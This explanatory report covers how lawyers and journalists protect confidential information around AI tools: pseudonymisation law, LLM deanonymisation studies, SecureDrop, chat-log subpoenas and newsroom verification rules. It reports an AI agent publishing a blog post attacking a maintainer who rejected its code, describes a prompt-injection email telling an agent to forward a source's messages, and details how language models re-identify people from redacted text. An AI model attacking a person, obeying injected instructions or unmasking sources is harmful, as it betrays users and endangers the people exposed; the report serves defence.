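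The EU Court of Justice considered the recipient's position in *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names, and kept the key. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, objected that the board had not told the shareholders and creditors that Deloitte would receive their comments.

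The court held that coded data are personal data for a recipient only if the recipient has means of identifying people that it is reasonably likely to use. But the board could identify the people who wrote the comments, so it had to tell them about Deloitte when it collected the comments, even if Deloitte could not identify them. The case concerned the data protection law for EU institutions, which uses the same definition of personal data as the GDPR.

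If the same reasoning applies to prompts, a European doctor who keeps a ledger of the replaced names is still handling personal data and may have to tell patients that an AI company will receive the altered text. The company's duties would depend on how easily it could identify the patients. The GDPR test for this includes the cost, the time and the technology available, so altered text that was anonymous to a recipient in 2018 may not be today.

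### Lawyers' hypotheticals

American lawyers had a related rule for talking to one another. Rule 1.6 of the American Bar Association's (ABA) model rules, which most states have adapted, generally forbids lawyers to reveal information about a client's case without informed consent. Comment 4 on the rule allows them to discuss a case as a hypothetical, provided there is no reasonable likelihood that the listener could work out who the client is or what situation is involved. An altered prompt is much like such a hypothetical, so removing the client's name is not enough if other details still identify the client or the situation.

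Under ABA Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, lawyers need a client's informed consent before entering information about the case into a self-learning generative AI tool, meaning one that may reuse what people type into it. A standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough. Changing the names does not obviously remove the need for consent, because the altered file is still about the client's case. To proceed without consent, a lawyer would have to be confident of meeting the test in comment 4.

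The Illinois Attorney Registration and Disciplinary Commission, which regulates the state's lawyers, comes closer to describing the ledger. Its guide to generative AI has a category called "De-Identified Information" for information that concerns a client but is not reasonably likely to reveal the client or the matter. Information that could still identify the client counts as confidential even without direct identifiers. The commission warns that AI systems are exceptionally good at finding patterns in text that looks anonymous to a human, and encourages lawyers to consider more formal de-identification methods, particularly in sensitive matters.

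In the Illinois guide's sample policy, the lawyer gives clients reasonable notice even when using only de-identified information. The Illinois ARDC also points lawyers to an older balancing test in comment 18. Under that test, they should weigh the sensitivity of the information and the likelihood of disclosure against the cost and difficulty of further safeguards and how much those safeguards would interfere with representing the client.

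In *Can Texas Lawyers Upload Client Files to ChatGPT?*, Walther (2026) argues that lawyers should not rely on anonymisation at all. Anonymisation leaves each lawyer to decide, in every prompt, which facts are safe to share, and the facts that make a prompt useful tend to be the ones that identify the client. Walther founded a company that promotes custom AI tools for law firms, so he has an interest in the conclusion. His objection still fits the zoo case well, because the lawyer followed the procedure and would have sent the detail about the leopard unless the final rereading had caught it.

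### Identifying people from text without names

The Illinois commission's warning cites a 2025 experiment by John Morris and colleagues on clinical notes from Weill Cornell Medicine in New York. They removed identifiers with three tools and used a language model to try to match each note to its patient. The model still matched 9% of the notes masked by the most effective tool.

Later experiments gave models access to the web. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about how they used AI, after redacting some details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, took the 24 interviews with scientists that mentioned published work and had a model search for the publications. The model found the publications for six of the interviews. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50. Some of the publications it found were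 theses, which have a single author. Li had no list of the true names, and so judged the matches by comparing the interviews with the publications.

When Li reported this, Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts released and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News whose identities they could check because the users had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They summarised the users' posts and removed names, account handles and web addresses. A model with web search correctly named 226 of the users (67%) and named the wrong person in 25 cases. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. Lermen and colleagues point out that these users were easier to find than most people, since someone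 who links to a LinkedIn profile is not trying to hide. They also tried 33 of the scientists' interviews and, again judging by hand, identified nine.

Wen and Li (2026) ran the closest test of a ledger in *AgentDoxx*. They built 822 artificial interviews around real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, so they knew who each interview was about. The five strongest set-ups each identified 47% to 48% of the people.

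Wen and Li then tried several defences on 143 of the transcripts, each already cracked by at least one of twelve set-ups. Before any defence, the twelve set-ups had an average success rate of 75%.

| Change to the transcript | Average success rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 75% |
| Software masks names and similar details | 62% |
| Software masks them, then a model paraphrases the text | 46% |
| A model replaces identifying details with plausible false ones | 34% |

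After the masking in the second row, at least one model still identified the right person in 85% of the transcripts. The clues were in ordinary phrases that masking software does not look for, such as a description of someone's role next to a project and a span of years. Changing the details worked better, which gives some support to the four people in Hu's study who mixed fact with fiction. But several models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and named the right person anyway. False facts can also spoil the answer the user wanted.

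Turning off web search helps only partly. Without it, three models still named between 15% and 28% of the 822 people from what they had learned in training.

These figures probably overstate the risk to an ordinary client. The researchers told the models to identify someone, the people all had a presence on the web, and models had already identified the people in the 143 transcripts. When Wen and Li searched all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews, they verified only 43 matches, or 3.4%. The true share may be higher, because they used a small model for at least part of the search and had no list of true names. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) mentions an earlier study that found a low risk for well-anonymised Swiss court rulings, though that study's researchers expected that the threat might grow.

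None of these experiments tested a file that a professional had carefully disguised by hand. A lawyer who removes identifying details such as the leopard, as well as the names, should do better than masking software, but nobody has measured by how much.

### Who the ledger can keep out

A ledger is most useful against people who come across the text without trying to identify anyone, such as a colleague glancing at a screen or an employee of the AI company reviewing a sample of chats. Someone who obtains a batch of chat records, by theft or legal demand, will also find nothing if they search it for "Helen Marsh".

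Replacing names gives less protection against a determined reader, and identifying people from the remaining details has become cheaper. At the prices Lermen and colleagues paid, trying to identify someone from each of 1,000 stolen chats would cost between $1,000 and $4,000 in total. Most attempts might fail, but a blackmailer would need only a few to succeed. The reader may also know whose account sent the prompt, as an AI company usually does, and a lawyer's name, town and speciality narrow down the possible clients considerably.

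The ledger gives no protection against people who already know the story. Tom Reyes would recognise the case at once, and he is the person the lawyer least wants to learn that Marsh would settle for £40,000. No pseudonym can protect this secret, because it lies in the content and not in the names. The chemist in Hu's study had seen this problem and left the results out of the prompt.

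## Keeping AI away from confidential sources in newsrooms

When changing the names in a file is not enough, journalists can take the blunter step of keeping it away from AI tools altogether. Newsrooms isolated files this way before they had chatbots, using a well-developed form of the workflow air-gap. Journalists have since adapted the practice to AI, mostly in looser versions.

### SecureDrop's offline computer

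SecureDrop is free software that lets a source send documents to a newsroom anonymously. The programmer Aaron Swartz and the journalist Kevin Poulsen designed it under the name DeadDrop, and the security specialist James Dolan helped build it. The Freedom of the Press Foundation (FPF), an American non-profit, took it over and released it in October 2013. More than 65 news organisations have adopted it.

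In the original set-up, a leaked file travels like this:

1. The source opens the newsroom's SecureDrop page in Tor Browser, which hides where the connection comes from, and uploads the file.
2. The newsroom's server encrypts the file. Only one computer, the Secure Viewing Station, holds the key to decrypt it.
3. A journalist downloads the encrypted file to a different computer and copies it to a USB stick.
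4. The journalist carries the stick to the Secure Viewing Station, which never connects to the internet or a local network, according to SecureDrop's *Set Up the Secure Viewing Station*.
5. The journalist copies the file onto that computer, wipes the stick, and only then decrypts the file.

SecureDrop's *Using the Secure Viewing Station* explains that a journalist who decrypts a file while it is still on the USB stick may leave a readable copy that someone could later recover.

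The file passes through networked machines, but once the server has encrypted it, nobody can read it on any of them. The air gap also limits the harm from malicious software. Newsrooms have to open files from strangers, and malware in a file has no easy way to send anything out of a computer with no connection.

This process is slow. The Guardian's *When security matters* describes a typical setup that includes a third machine for emailing the results to the right reporter, and mentions the "USB sticks, time and patience" involved. Slides in LibrePlanet's *SecureDrop Workstation* (2021) put a round trip at about an hour.

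Freedom of the Press Foundation has since moved from the physical gap to SecureDrop Workstation, which became generally available in 2024, according to the foundation's *RightsCon introduction to SecureDrop Workstation* (2025). It is a single laptop running Qubes OS, which divides the computer into isolated compartments. The compartment holding the decryption key has no network access. Each leaked file opens in a temporary offline compartment that disappears when the journalist closes the file.

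SecureDrop's developers concede that the separate computer offered strong protection against theft of files. But journalists could update it only by USB stick, and some newsrooms fell behind on updates. Malicious software could also get information out on a USB stick, or by displaying a QR code that the journalist scanned with a phone. The new laptop updates itself, though a flaw in Qubes could let an attacker send files straight to the internet. In effect, FPF gave up some isolation for a system that busy people would keep in working order.

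### Sorting material and running models locally

Few reporters need strong protection for everything they handle, so safeguards for AI use start with sorting material by sensitivity. In the Journalism AI Library's *Privacy*, a discussion card for newsroom workshops, Mwende Mukwanyaga of the group AI Salon advises putting sensitive source material into an outside AI tool only if the tool guarantees encryption and deletion, or if the reporter has anonymised the material first. For confidential investigations, Mukwanyaga suggests AI that runs offline on the newsroom's own machines.

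The Freedom of the Press Foundation is strictest about off-the-record conversations and anything that identifies a source who must stay private indefinitely. It wants journalists to keep these out of public AI tools even if they trust the company.

A reporter investigating a hospital might therefore use ChatGPT to summarise the hospital's published accounts, transcribe nurse interviews on a laptop, and read a leaked personnel file without any AI. The reporter has to decide which level applies to each item before opening the tool. The recording of a routine interview may need to move up a level if the nurse asks to go off the record partway through.

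Transcription is the easiest job to bring in-house. Popular services such as Otter.ai process recordings on their own servers, but a reporter can download OpenAI's Whisper, a speech-recognition model, and run it on a laptop. For text, FPF points to GPT4All and Ollama, two free programs that run language models locally.

GPT4All can also search a folder of documents and answer questions about them entirely on the reporter's own machine. It splits the files into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning. When the reporter asks a question, the program converts the question in the same way, finds the passages with the most similar numbers, and gives them to the model to answer from.

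A laptop running a local model may still be connected to the internet, where malicious software can reach it, and some programs can contact outside servers. A reporter can check whether the tool depends on those servers by switching off the connection and seeing if it still works. Models that fit on a laptop are also usually weaker than those AI companies sell, which matters for a long and complicated file.

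Reporters who receive a leak through SecureDrop can't easily search it with a local model. SecureDrop's developers hope to add more tools for processing leaked files, but for now they ask journalists not to install other software on the Workstation. A reporter who wants to use a local model therefore has to move the files to another computer, losing some of SecureDrop's protection.

### What an AI company can do with a reporter's prompts

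The first of the four threats FPF warns about is the provider's own staff. Most stand-alone AI tools run on the provider's servers without end-to-end encryption, so the company can read what a journalist submits. It may also learn the journalist's account details, internet address and time of use. OpenAI uses software to scan conversations for signs of danger and passes some to human reviewers, according to a Washington Post investigation quoted in Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026).

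Data breaches could expose whatever the AI company has stored. A model trained on users' prompts might also learn a source's name from one user and repeat it to another. *Should AI Write My Headline?* (Navaroli, 2026) cites a Stanford study from September 2025 of six large American developers, all of which appeared to train on users' chats by default. FPF has not seen attackers extract prompts this way to any meaningful extent in the real world, but it warns that an ordinary user can do little to remove information once a model has learned it.

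The fourth threat is a legal demand, such as a subpoena, which can force a company to hand over records it would rather keep private. Common precautions differ in which of these threats they address.

| Precaution | Company staff and data breaches | Training | Legal demand to the company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turning off training in the settings | No protection | Protects | No protection |
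| Business contract under which the company stores nothing | Mostly protects | Protects | Mostly protects |
| End-to-end encrypted chatbot | Mostly protects | Protects | Protects the text, but perhaps not account details |
| Local model | Protects | Protects | Protects |

The setting that journalists can change most easily therefore covers only training, which current evidence suggests is the least pressing of the four. None of these precautions helps much if police seize the reporter's own computer.

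### Subpoenas for reporters' prompts

American journalists have good reason to plan for legal demands. Early in 2026 the FBI searched a Washington Post reporter's home and took her electronic devices. In July the Justice Department subpoenaed three New York Times reporters who had covered security concerns about the new Air Force One, a gift from Qatar (Richer and Tucker, 2026, *New York Times files motion to quash subpoenas served on journalists*). The department withdrew the subpoenas later that month after admitting legal errors (Sisak, Tucker and Neumeister, 2026, *Government withdraws subpoenas of 3 reporters for The New York Times*).

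Private opponents also try to force journalists to reveal their sources. A scientist subpoenaed the journalist Catherine Herridge for hers, and Stern (2026) argues in *Journalists Could Be Forced to Out Their Sources* that investigative reporting will be in danger unless the Supreme Court takes her case.

Those subpoenas went to the reporters, who knew about them and could fight them. The subject of an investigation could instead ask a court to make an AI company produce a reporter's prompts. In *Could journalists’ AI prompts be subpoenaed?*, an interview from Arizona State University's Howard Center, the media lawyer David Bodney calls such prompts a roadmap to the reporting process. He thinks the First Amendment should protect them, depending on the circumstances. A reporter who is not a party to the case would have a better chance of keeping them private than one being sued for defamation.

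Prompts could also hurt a reporter who is defending a story in court. If the reporter had asked a chatbot to "find something that will finish off" a mayor, the other side could use that as evidence of ill will, which Arizona law calls common-law malice. Ill will is different from actual malice in American constitutional law, which means publishing something while knowing it is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is true. But Bodney points out that a note written at the time may be more persuasive than the reporter's testimony two years later.

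Bodney considers prompts similar to emails and texts, and advises journalists to assume that an opponent could obtain anything they write while reporting. He recommends that newsrooms have a consistent policy on how long to keep prompts, perhaps matching the time limit for bringing a libel claim. The worst time to start deleting them is just after the subject of a story makes a threat. Deletion might also destroy evidence that the reporter was fair.

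A local model doesn't remove any of these risks, since a court can order a reporter to hand over files from a laptop. But the demand has to come to the newsroom, whose lawyers can contest it.

### The order that OpenAI keep deleted chats

A newsroom's deletion policy may not protect sources if an AI company keeps copies. OpenAI normally removes deleted ChatGPT conversations from its systems within 30 days. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered the company to preserve them. The New York Times and other news organisations were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and thought the conversations might contain evidence.

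The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), and most developers who used OpenAI's models in their own software. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu plans, or developers whose contracts provided for no storage. OpenAI appealed to the district judge, Sidney Stein, who upheld the order in June, according to Rubenfeld and Whitford's *OpenAI must continue retaining ChatGPT conversation logs, US judge affirms* (2025).

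OpenAI and the news organisations then settled this part of the dispute, according to *OpenAI, News Plaintiffs Reach Agreement Ending ChatGPT Output Preservation* (Mealey's, 2025). On 9 October Wang lifted the general duty to preserve new chats, which OpenAI says ended on 26 September. *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* (Willison, 2025) notes that logs OpenAI had already saved remained accessible, and that the company still had to keep data from accounts the Times had flagged.

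As of late October 2025, OpenAI was still storing some chats from April to September, which only a small legal and security team could access. If a reporter deleted a conversation about a source in June, OpenAI may therefore still have had a copy.

Stein's order of 5 January 2026 went further, upholding rulings that OpenAI must give the other side a sample of 20 million chat logs (Data Privacy and Security Insider, *When Chats Become Evidence*, 2026). OpenAI had proposed searching the logs and handing over only the relevant conversations. Stein also rejected its privacy objection, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

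The logs were de-identified, which makes it harder to identify anyone in them, but experiments with redacted interviews suggest that a determined reader sometimes still could. The news organisations wanted evidence of copying, not anyone's sources. Still, it is awkward that publishers whose reporters depend on confidentiality helped establish that a court can order the release of strangers' chats in bulk.

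### United States v. Heppner

In February 2026 a New York federal judge, Jed Rakoff, considered whether a defendant's conversations with an AI model were legally privileged. Prosecutors had accused Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning he was a target of the investigation, Heppner used Anthropic's Claude to work out what the government might charge and how he might respond. The FBI seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges when it searched his home.

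American law protects a communication between client and lawyer if they keep it confidential and its purpose is legal advice. Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, found that the documents failed at least two of these tests:

- Claude is not a lawyer, so these were not communications between client and lawyer. Rakoff thought this enough to settle the matter.
- The exchanges were not confidential. Anthropic's privacy policy told users that it collected their inputs and Claude's outputs, used them for training and might disclose them to third parties, including government regulators.
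- Heppner did not use Claude to obtain legal advice. His lawyers had not told him to use it, so what mattered was whether he wanted legal advice from Claude itself, and Claude disclaims giving any. Rakoff thought this perhaps a closer question, since Heppner's lawyers said he had used Claude in order to talk to them.

Heppner's documents did not become privileged when he later sent them to his lawyers. Rakoff also held that Heppner had given up any privilege in information from his lawyers by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic. The separate rule protecting material that lawyers prepare for a case did not apply either, because Heppner had acted on his own. Rakoff suggested that if the lawyers had told Heppner to use Claude, it might have counted as something like a lawyer's assistant.

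Other courts have been more protective. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) contrasts Heppner with a Michigan case about someone who used ChatGPT while representing themselves in a civil suit. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* pairs the ruling with *Warner v. Gilbarco*, which protected work prepared with AI. Gil (2026) reported in the Israeli newspaper Globes that by the end of June 2026 a Texas court had also protected a ChatGPT consultation in a commercial dispute. The foundation lists questions that Rakoff left open, including whether a private AI tool or a different privacy policy would change the result.

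Heppner was not a journalist, and reporters rely on different protections, mainly the First Amendment and state shield laws. But an opponent could still use the reasoning about confidentiality against them. If accepting a privacy policy like Anthropic's means giving up any reasonable expectation of confidentiality, the opponent might argue that a reporter who typed a source's name into an AI tool had already disclosed it to an outsider.

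A local model would weaken that argument, but it would not have kept the documents from the FBI, which found them in Heppner's home and did not need to get them from Anthropic. Reporters who worry about a search therefore need to encrypt their devices and keep less on them, wherever the model runs.

So far such cases are rare. The Washington Post found chatbot logs cited in 12 court cases over two years, although police and litigants don't have to present in court everything they obtain. OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts to governments in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier but still very few for a service with hundreds of millions of users. The low average risk may not apply to a reporter with a government source, because leak investigators look for particular people.

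### From security guides to newsroom rules

Unlike the pseudonym ledger, this safeguard had organisations ready to promote it. FPF already helped newsrooms with digital security, and it added a series of guides to stand-alone chatbots, AI features in existing software, and AI agents. In May 2025 The Intercept's Press Freedom Defense Fund ran a 45-minute online workshop, *Safeguarding Journalism in the AI Era*. It taught journalists to switch off AI features in Microsoft 365, Google Workspace, Zoom and Adobe software, and covered transcription tools that don't use cloud AI.

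The advice then spread from journalists to their sources. Delphine Halgand-Mishra runs The Signals Network, a group that supports whistleblowers. In *Whistleblowers, Stop Talking to Generative AI Chatbots*, she tells them to stay away from the tools entirely. On 24 September 2026, SecureDrop added a similar warning to the text it recommends for newsrooms' tips pages, as it announced in *Warning sources against using AI chatbots*. Newsrooms that update their pages will pass the rule on to people who have never read a security guide.

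Most newsroom guidance on keeping confidential sources away from AI is advisory. The Markup, an American technology publication, has the clearest binding rule, which bans putting unpublished drafts into public AI chatbots. Navaroli, who runs a journalism ethics centre at Columbia University, recommends this ban. The Associated Press, which has a licensing deal with OpenAI, only "urges" its journalists to keep confidential or sensitive information out of AI tools.

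The Markup's ban refers to drafts and public chatbots, so a reporter might wonder whether it also covers a source's recording or a paid tool. The AP's rule covers all confidential material but leaves the decision to the reporter. Nobody seems to have measured whether either rule keeps source material out of chatbots, and a breach would normally leave no trace an editor could see.

### How the separation fails

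A rule about chatbots relies on the reporter knowing when AI is involved. Software companies now add AI features to the tools newsrooms already use for calls, documents and email, sometimes through updates the newsroom didn't request. A reporter can obey a ban on ChatGPT and still hold a confidential interview on a video call that an AI feature is summarising.

AI features built into phones and laptops pose the same problem. The Freedom of the Press Foundation considers Apple Intelligence relatively low-risk because it handles most simple requests on the device and, according to Apple, even the company can't see the rest. Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini send significant amounts of data to servers that the companies can access. Users can limit Copilot to some extent, but the foundation warns that Gemini is much harder to turn off on Android phones.

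AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software, make it harder to keep AI away from confidential sources. An agent that schedules interviews may request access to the reporter's calendar and inbox, including messages from sources. It is also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or message to trick the AI. For example, an attacker could email the reporter hidden instructions for the agent to forward everything from a particular address.

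Prompt injection does the most damage when an agent can read both private data and untrusted material and can communicate with the outside world. Investigative reporters work with private data and untrusted material every day, so outside communication is the only one of the three they can cut off. FPF considers prompt injection unsolved and perhaps unsolvable, and advises journalists to keep agents off any device or network that handles highly sensitive material. An offline model could still follow a hidden instruction in a leaked document, but it couldn't send anything out.

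Newsrooms have even less control over what sources do before they get in touch. Halgand-Mishra reports that several whistleblowers recently approached The Signals Network because ChatGPT had recommended it. She was glad of the referrals but worried about how much the whistleblowers had told the chatbot. Someone who types "I work in procurement and my boss is faking invoices" while logged in creates a record under their own name before any reporter can promise to protect them.

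When one of her colleagues posed as a whistleblower, ChatGPT warned that the chat was not a secure channel. But a warning like that may come after the source has described the case. SecureDrop's new text may also come too late, because many people will read it only once they have decided where to send their documents. Those documents may now matter more to reporters, who have had to rely more on insiders because American public records requests have become less effective, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *SecureDrop looking back at 2025* (2025).

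Small newsrooms also struggle with the cost. SecureDrop is free, but it needs dedicated equipment and someone who can run it. OpenNews' *Using SecureDrop Safely* recommends asking FPF for help because simple installation mistakes could severely weaken its security. Local models need a reasonably powerful computer and some technical skill, and Navaroli notes that they are still uncommon. She would like newsrooms to share tools through an alliance that researchers proposed in 2025.

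Peter Deselaers of the German media development organisation DW Akademie, another contributor to the Journalism AI Library, says that professional tools handle data better but are mostly unavailable or unaffordable in regions such as Southern Africa. For example, the 2025 preservation order exempted customers on OpenAI's Enterprise plan, but a freelancer using the free version could not permanently delete a chat.

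## Newsroom rules for checking what AI produces

Journalists already had a rule to treat tips and anonymous claims as leads and confirm them some other way before publishing. In August 2023 the Associated Press (AP), the American news agency, extended that rule to AI. In *Standards around generative AI*, Barrett told AP journalists to treat any AI output as "unvetted source material" and apply the agency's usual sourcing standards to it.

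### Checking a quotation, a number and a summary

Under those standards, an AP reporter may use an unnamed person's information only if, among other conditions, the person is reliable and in a position to know it directly, and a manager approves. A chatbot has no direct knowledge of anything except its own output, so by that test its answer can't support a published fact, though it can point the reporter to a person, recording or document that does. A chatbot is also harder to vet than a human tipster, because it may invent a source when the reporter asks how it knows something.

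The reporter has to check each quotation word for word against the recording, transcript or original text. A close match isn't enough, because models sometimes put quotation marks around a paraphrase. If the reporter can't find the words, they can call the speaker or drop the quotation.

Errors in a chatbot's numbers can be hard to spot. Suppose a chatbot tells a reporter that a city's police budget has risen 12% to $51.4 million. The new total is correct, but the council approved $48 million last year, so the increase is 7%. The chatbot calculated the increase from $45.9 million, a figure in an early draft of last year's budget. Both budget totals it used appear in city documents, so a quick search would seem to confirm the claim. The reporter has to find out what each total measures and recalculate the increase.

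Summaries take the longest to check because they can mislead by leaving something out, which a checker can discover only by reading the original. In 2023 Fred Riehl, who edited a firearms news site, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. According to the summary, the suit accused a radio host, Mark Walters, of embezzlement, but the suit had nothing to do with him. Riehl asked one of the plaintiffs, learned that the claim was false and published nothing. Walters sued OpenAI for libel and lost in 2025, partly because Riehl had not believed what he read.

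Barrett also says journalists should not use material if checking leaves any doubt about whether it is authentic.

### From a ban on AI copy to supervised drafting

Newsrooms had a recent warning when they began writing these rules. From late 2022, the technology site CNET published 77 financial explainers written with AI and told readers that its editors had reviewed and fact-checked them. After outsiders found mistakes, CNET went back through the articles and corrected 41 of them, though some corrections were minor.

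By August 2023 most news companies allowed some use of AI under human supervision, but many of the new guidelines barred it from writing articles, according to Axios' *Newsrooms grapple with rules for AI* (2023). The AP let staff experiment with ChatGPT but not use it to create publishable content. But the AP's Barrett told Poynter (2023), an American journalism institute, that a reporter could have ChatGPT summarise an article if someone edited the summary like any other copy. She also told Bauder (2023) that she expected to update the guidance every three months.

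The rules spread largely by copying. *Policies in Parallel* (Becker, Simon and Crum, 2023) compared guidelines from 52 news organisations in 12 countries and found them similar, with few plans for enforcement. Newsroom leaders interviewed for Columbia Journalism Review's *How to develop AI guidelines* named the AP's standards and a starter kit from Poynter among their models.

*Newsroom Policies for AI in Journalism* (2026), from the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), is the broadest comparison. It draws on three peer-reviewed papers that together covered 97 policies. The policies shared an emphasis on being open about AI use, supervising the tools and having a person verify the output. Few turned these priorities into concrete steps or included a clear means of oversight. CNTI doesn't say how many require human review, disclosure or an editor's approval. Such a count would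 be hard to interpret, because a policy that allows "appropriate" use without defining it could count as strict or lax.

In late 2024, about 80% of 221 journalists in the Global South told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that their newsroom had no AI policy, though CNTI expects that figure to have changed since.

The AP soon allowed more uses of AI. By September 2024 it was trying AI for Spanish translations, short summaries and headlines, as *AP updates guidance on generative AI standards* describes. The AI worked from stories by AP journalists, and an AP journalist edited each result. The agency also promised to label the translations.

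The current rule, as MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026) reported it in July, goes further. AP journalists may use AI for:

- early research, transcription and summaries of documents;
- translation;
- help with grammar, spelling, search optimisation, headlines and story summaries.

AI may not replace original reporting, verifying sources, fact-checking or editorial judgement, and a journalist must review everything it produces.

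The rules require the same review for every use, but some uses take much more work to check. An editor can check a headline against a finished AP story in a minute. Someone using AI for early research has no finished story to compare it with and has to find the evidence. The original comparison of AI output with a tip fits research well but headlines less well, because checking a headline is more like correcting a colleague's draft.

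Fabrice Fries, chairman of the French news agency AFP, says in *Human judgment must guide AI use in journalism, says AFP chairman* (Chen, 2026) that AI may assist AFP's journalism but not generate content. Even when software identifies a video as a deepfake, he says, a journalist must make the final judgement. By contrast, Poynter's *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* (2025) allows chatbots to answer readers without prior human review, provided that the newsroom trains them on verified material and monitors them regularly.

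Newsrooms are also asking reviewers to handle more AI text. *It's bots vs. reporters at the AP* (Tani, 2026) describes a reporting fellowship at the Cleveland Plain Dealer in which reporters would file notes to an AI writing tool instead of writing stories. One applicant withdrew after learning this. In the argument that followed, one of the AP's leaders on AI told staff that resistance was "futile". A reporter in such a job would have to check every sentence of the article against the notes, and would have less time to do so if the paper expected more stories.

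Some errors get past a careful reviewer. CNTI gives the example of translation software that assumes doctors are men and nurses are women. The translation reads naturally, so an editor who doesn't know the original language has no reason to question it.

### The Sun-Times reading list

On 18 May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer supplement with a list of 15 recommended books, ten of which did not exist. The list credited real novelists with invented titles, such as *Tidewater Dreams* by Isabel Allende and *The Last Algorithm* by Andy Weir, and described their plots. The Philadelphia Inquirer ran the same list.

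Neither paper's newsroom had produced the supplement. Marco Buscaglia, a freelancer, wrote it for King Features, a Hearst-owned syndication company that sold it to newspapers. Buscaglia told the technology site 404 Media that he used AI for background and normally checked the results, but had not done so this time.

Buscaglia, King Features and the Sun-Times could each have caught the error. Buscaglia skipped his check, and King Features either did not check the titles or checked them badly. The Sun-Times did not put bought-in supplements through editorial review. A marketing executive at the paper's owner, Chicago Public Media, admitted that the company had wrongly assumed King Features had an editorial process. The paper was also short-staffed, having lost about a fifth of its staff to buyouts that spring.

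King Features ended Buscaglia's contract, saying he had broken its strict policy against creating content with AI. Chicago Public Media removed the supplement from the digital edition and did not charge subscribers for it. It also promised editorial oversight and clearer labels for such material.

The ban at King Features did not help, because it depended on the freelancer obeying it and nobody seems to have checked the result. Looking up each title in a library catalogue would have exposed the fakes, whether a machine or a person had invented them. The AP had anticipated this problem in 2023, when Barrett encouraged staff to make sure that outside material contained no AI-generated content. AI text is difficult to recognise, so checking the facts is usually more reliable than guessing whether AI wrote the text.

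### Fabricated quotations at Ars Technica

Ars Technica, a technology news site owned by Condé Nast, had its own AI policy when it published an article containing fabricated quotations on 13 February 2026. The article was about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a widely used charting program. He had rejected code from an AI agent, and the agent had then published a blog post attacking him. Shambaugh read the article and found quotations attributed to him that he had never said or written.

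One of the two reporters explained publicly that he had been working while ill and had tried to use an AI tool to pull exact quotations from Shambaugh's blog. The tool refused, so he pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why. He ended up with paraphrases, mistook them for Shambaugh's own words, and did not check them against the blog before publication. He took sole responsibility and said his co-author had played no part in the error.

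He skipped the simplest check for a quotation, which is to compare it with the original. The original was public, and he had already had it open. His editors were unlikely to catch the mistake, because editors generally trust a reporter's quotations unless something looks odd, and these sounded like Shambaugh.

Ken Fisher, the site's editor, retracted the article two days later and apologised to Shambaugh. He pointed out that Ars Technica banned AI-generated material unless it was labelled and used for demonstration. But a reporter who used AI to organise his notes and wrote the article himself could easily think the ban did not apply to him. A rule requiring reporters to check every quotation against its source would have covered this case without anyone having to decide what counts as AI-generated.

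The site reviewed his recent work, found no other cases and promised readers a guide to how it uses AI. Futurism reported in early March that he had lost his job.

The New York Times had a similar failure within months. In May 2026 the paper disclosed in a correction that an article by its Canada bureau chief contained a quotation fabricated by AI, according to Arab News' *NYT warns freelancers over AI use following string of accidents* (2026). The Times lets staff use approved AI tools but bars freelancers from using AI to draft, edit or rephrase copy. Later that month it reportedly warned freelancers about the ban, although the bureau chief was a staff member.

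Both of these errors came to light fairly quickly, but Claudia Báez, a member of CNTI's working group, says AI-generated misinformation went unnoticed for months at the Colombian newspaper El Espectador. She reports that Latin American journalists often use personal AI accounts without oversight, so "human in the loop" remains a concept rather than a working safeguard.

### What enforces a voluntary rule

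Hardly any democracies can bar someone from practising journalism as they can from medicine or law, though Italy requires professional journalists to join an official register. The best-known American code of ethics, from the Society of Professional Journalists, is voluntary. *For a century, journalists have had a voluntary ethics code* (Noveck, 2026) reports that the code's 2026 draft revision, due for a members' vote that October, adds that journalists are responsible for their work "regardless of tools and technologies used". The society has about 4,000 members and cannot punish anyone who ignores the code.

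Corrections are the most common sanction. They are easy to issue and embarrass the people responsible, but they only follow errors that someone notices. Shambaugh had good reason to read an article about himself, but a reader who can't find *Tidewater Dreams* in a shop may assume it has sold out rather than suspect an error.

Employers can also dismiss people, as Ars Technica did. Dismissal puts most of the blame on the last person to handle the text, even if the employer set the deadlines or bought the tools. Eric Deggans, who sits on the society's ethics committee, complains that some owners press their staff to act unethically. Those employees can cite the code when they object, but it doesn't protect them.

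Union contracts can bind employers to AI safeguards. Politico's contract required human oversight of AI used in newsgathering, and advance notice of new technology that would change journalists' jobs. In 2025 an arbitrator found the company had broken the contract, in part by publishing AI summaries of live political events without that oversight. A union without such a clause has less to rely on. State of Digital Publishing reports that Britain's National Union of Journalists objected when managers at one outlet allegedly used ChatGPT and Claude during a strike to suggest headlines and describe photographs. Management disputed the details.

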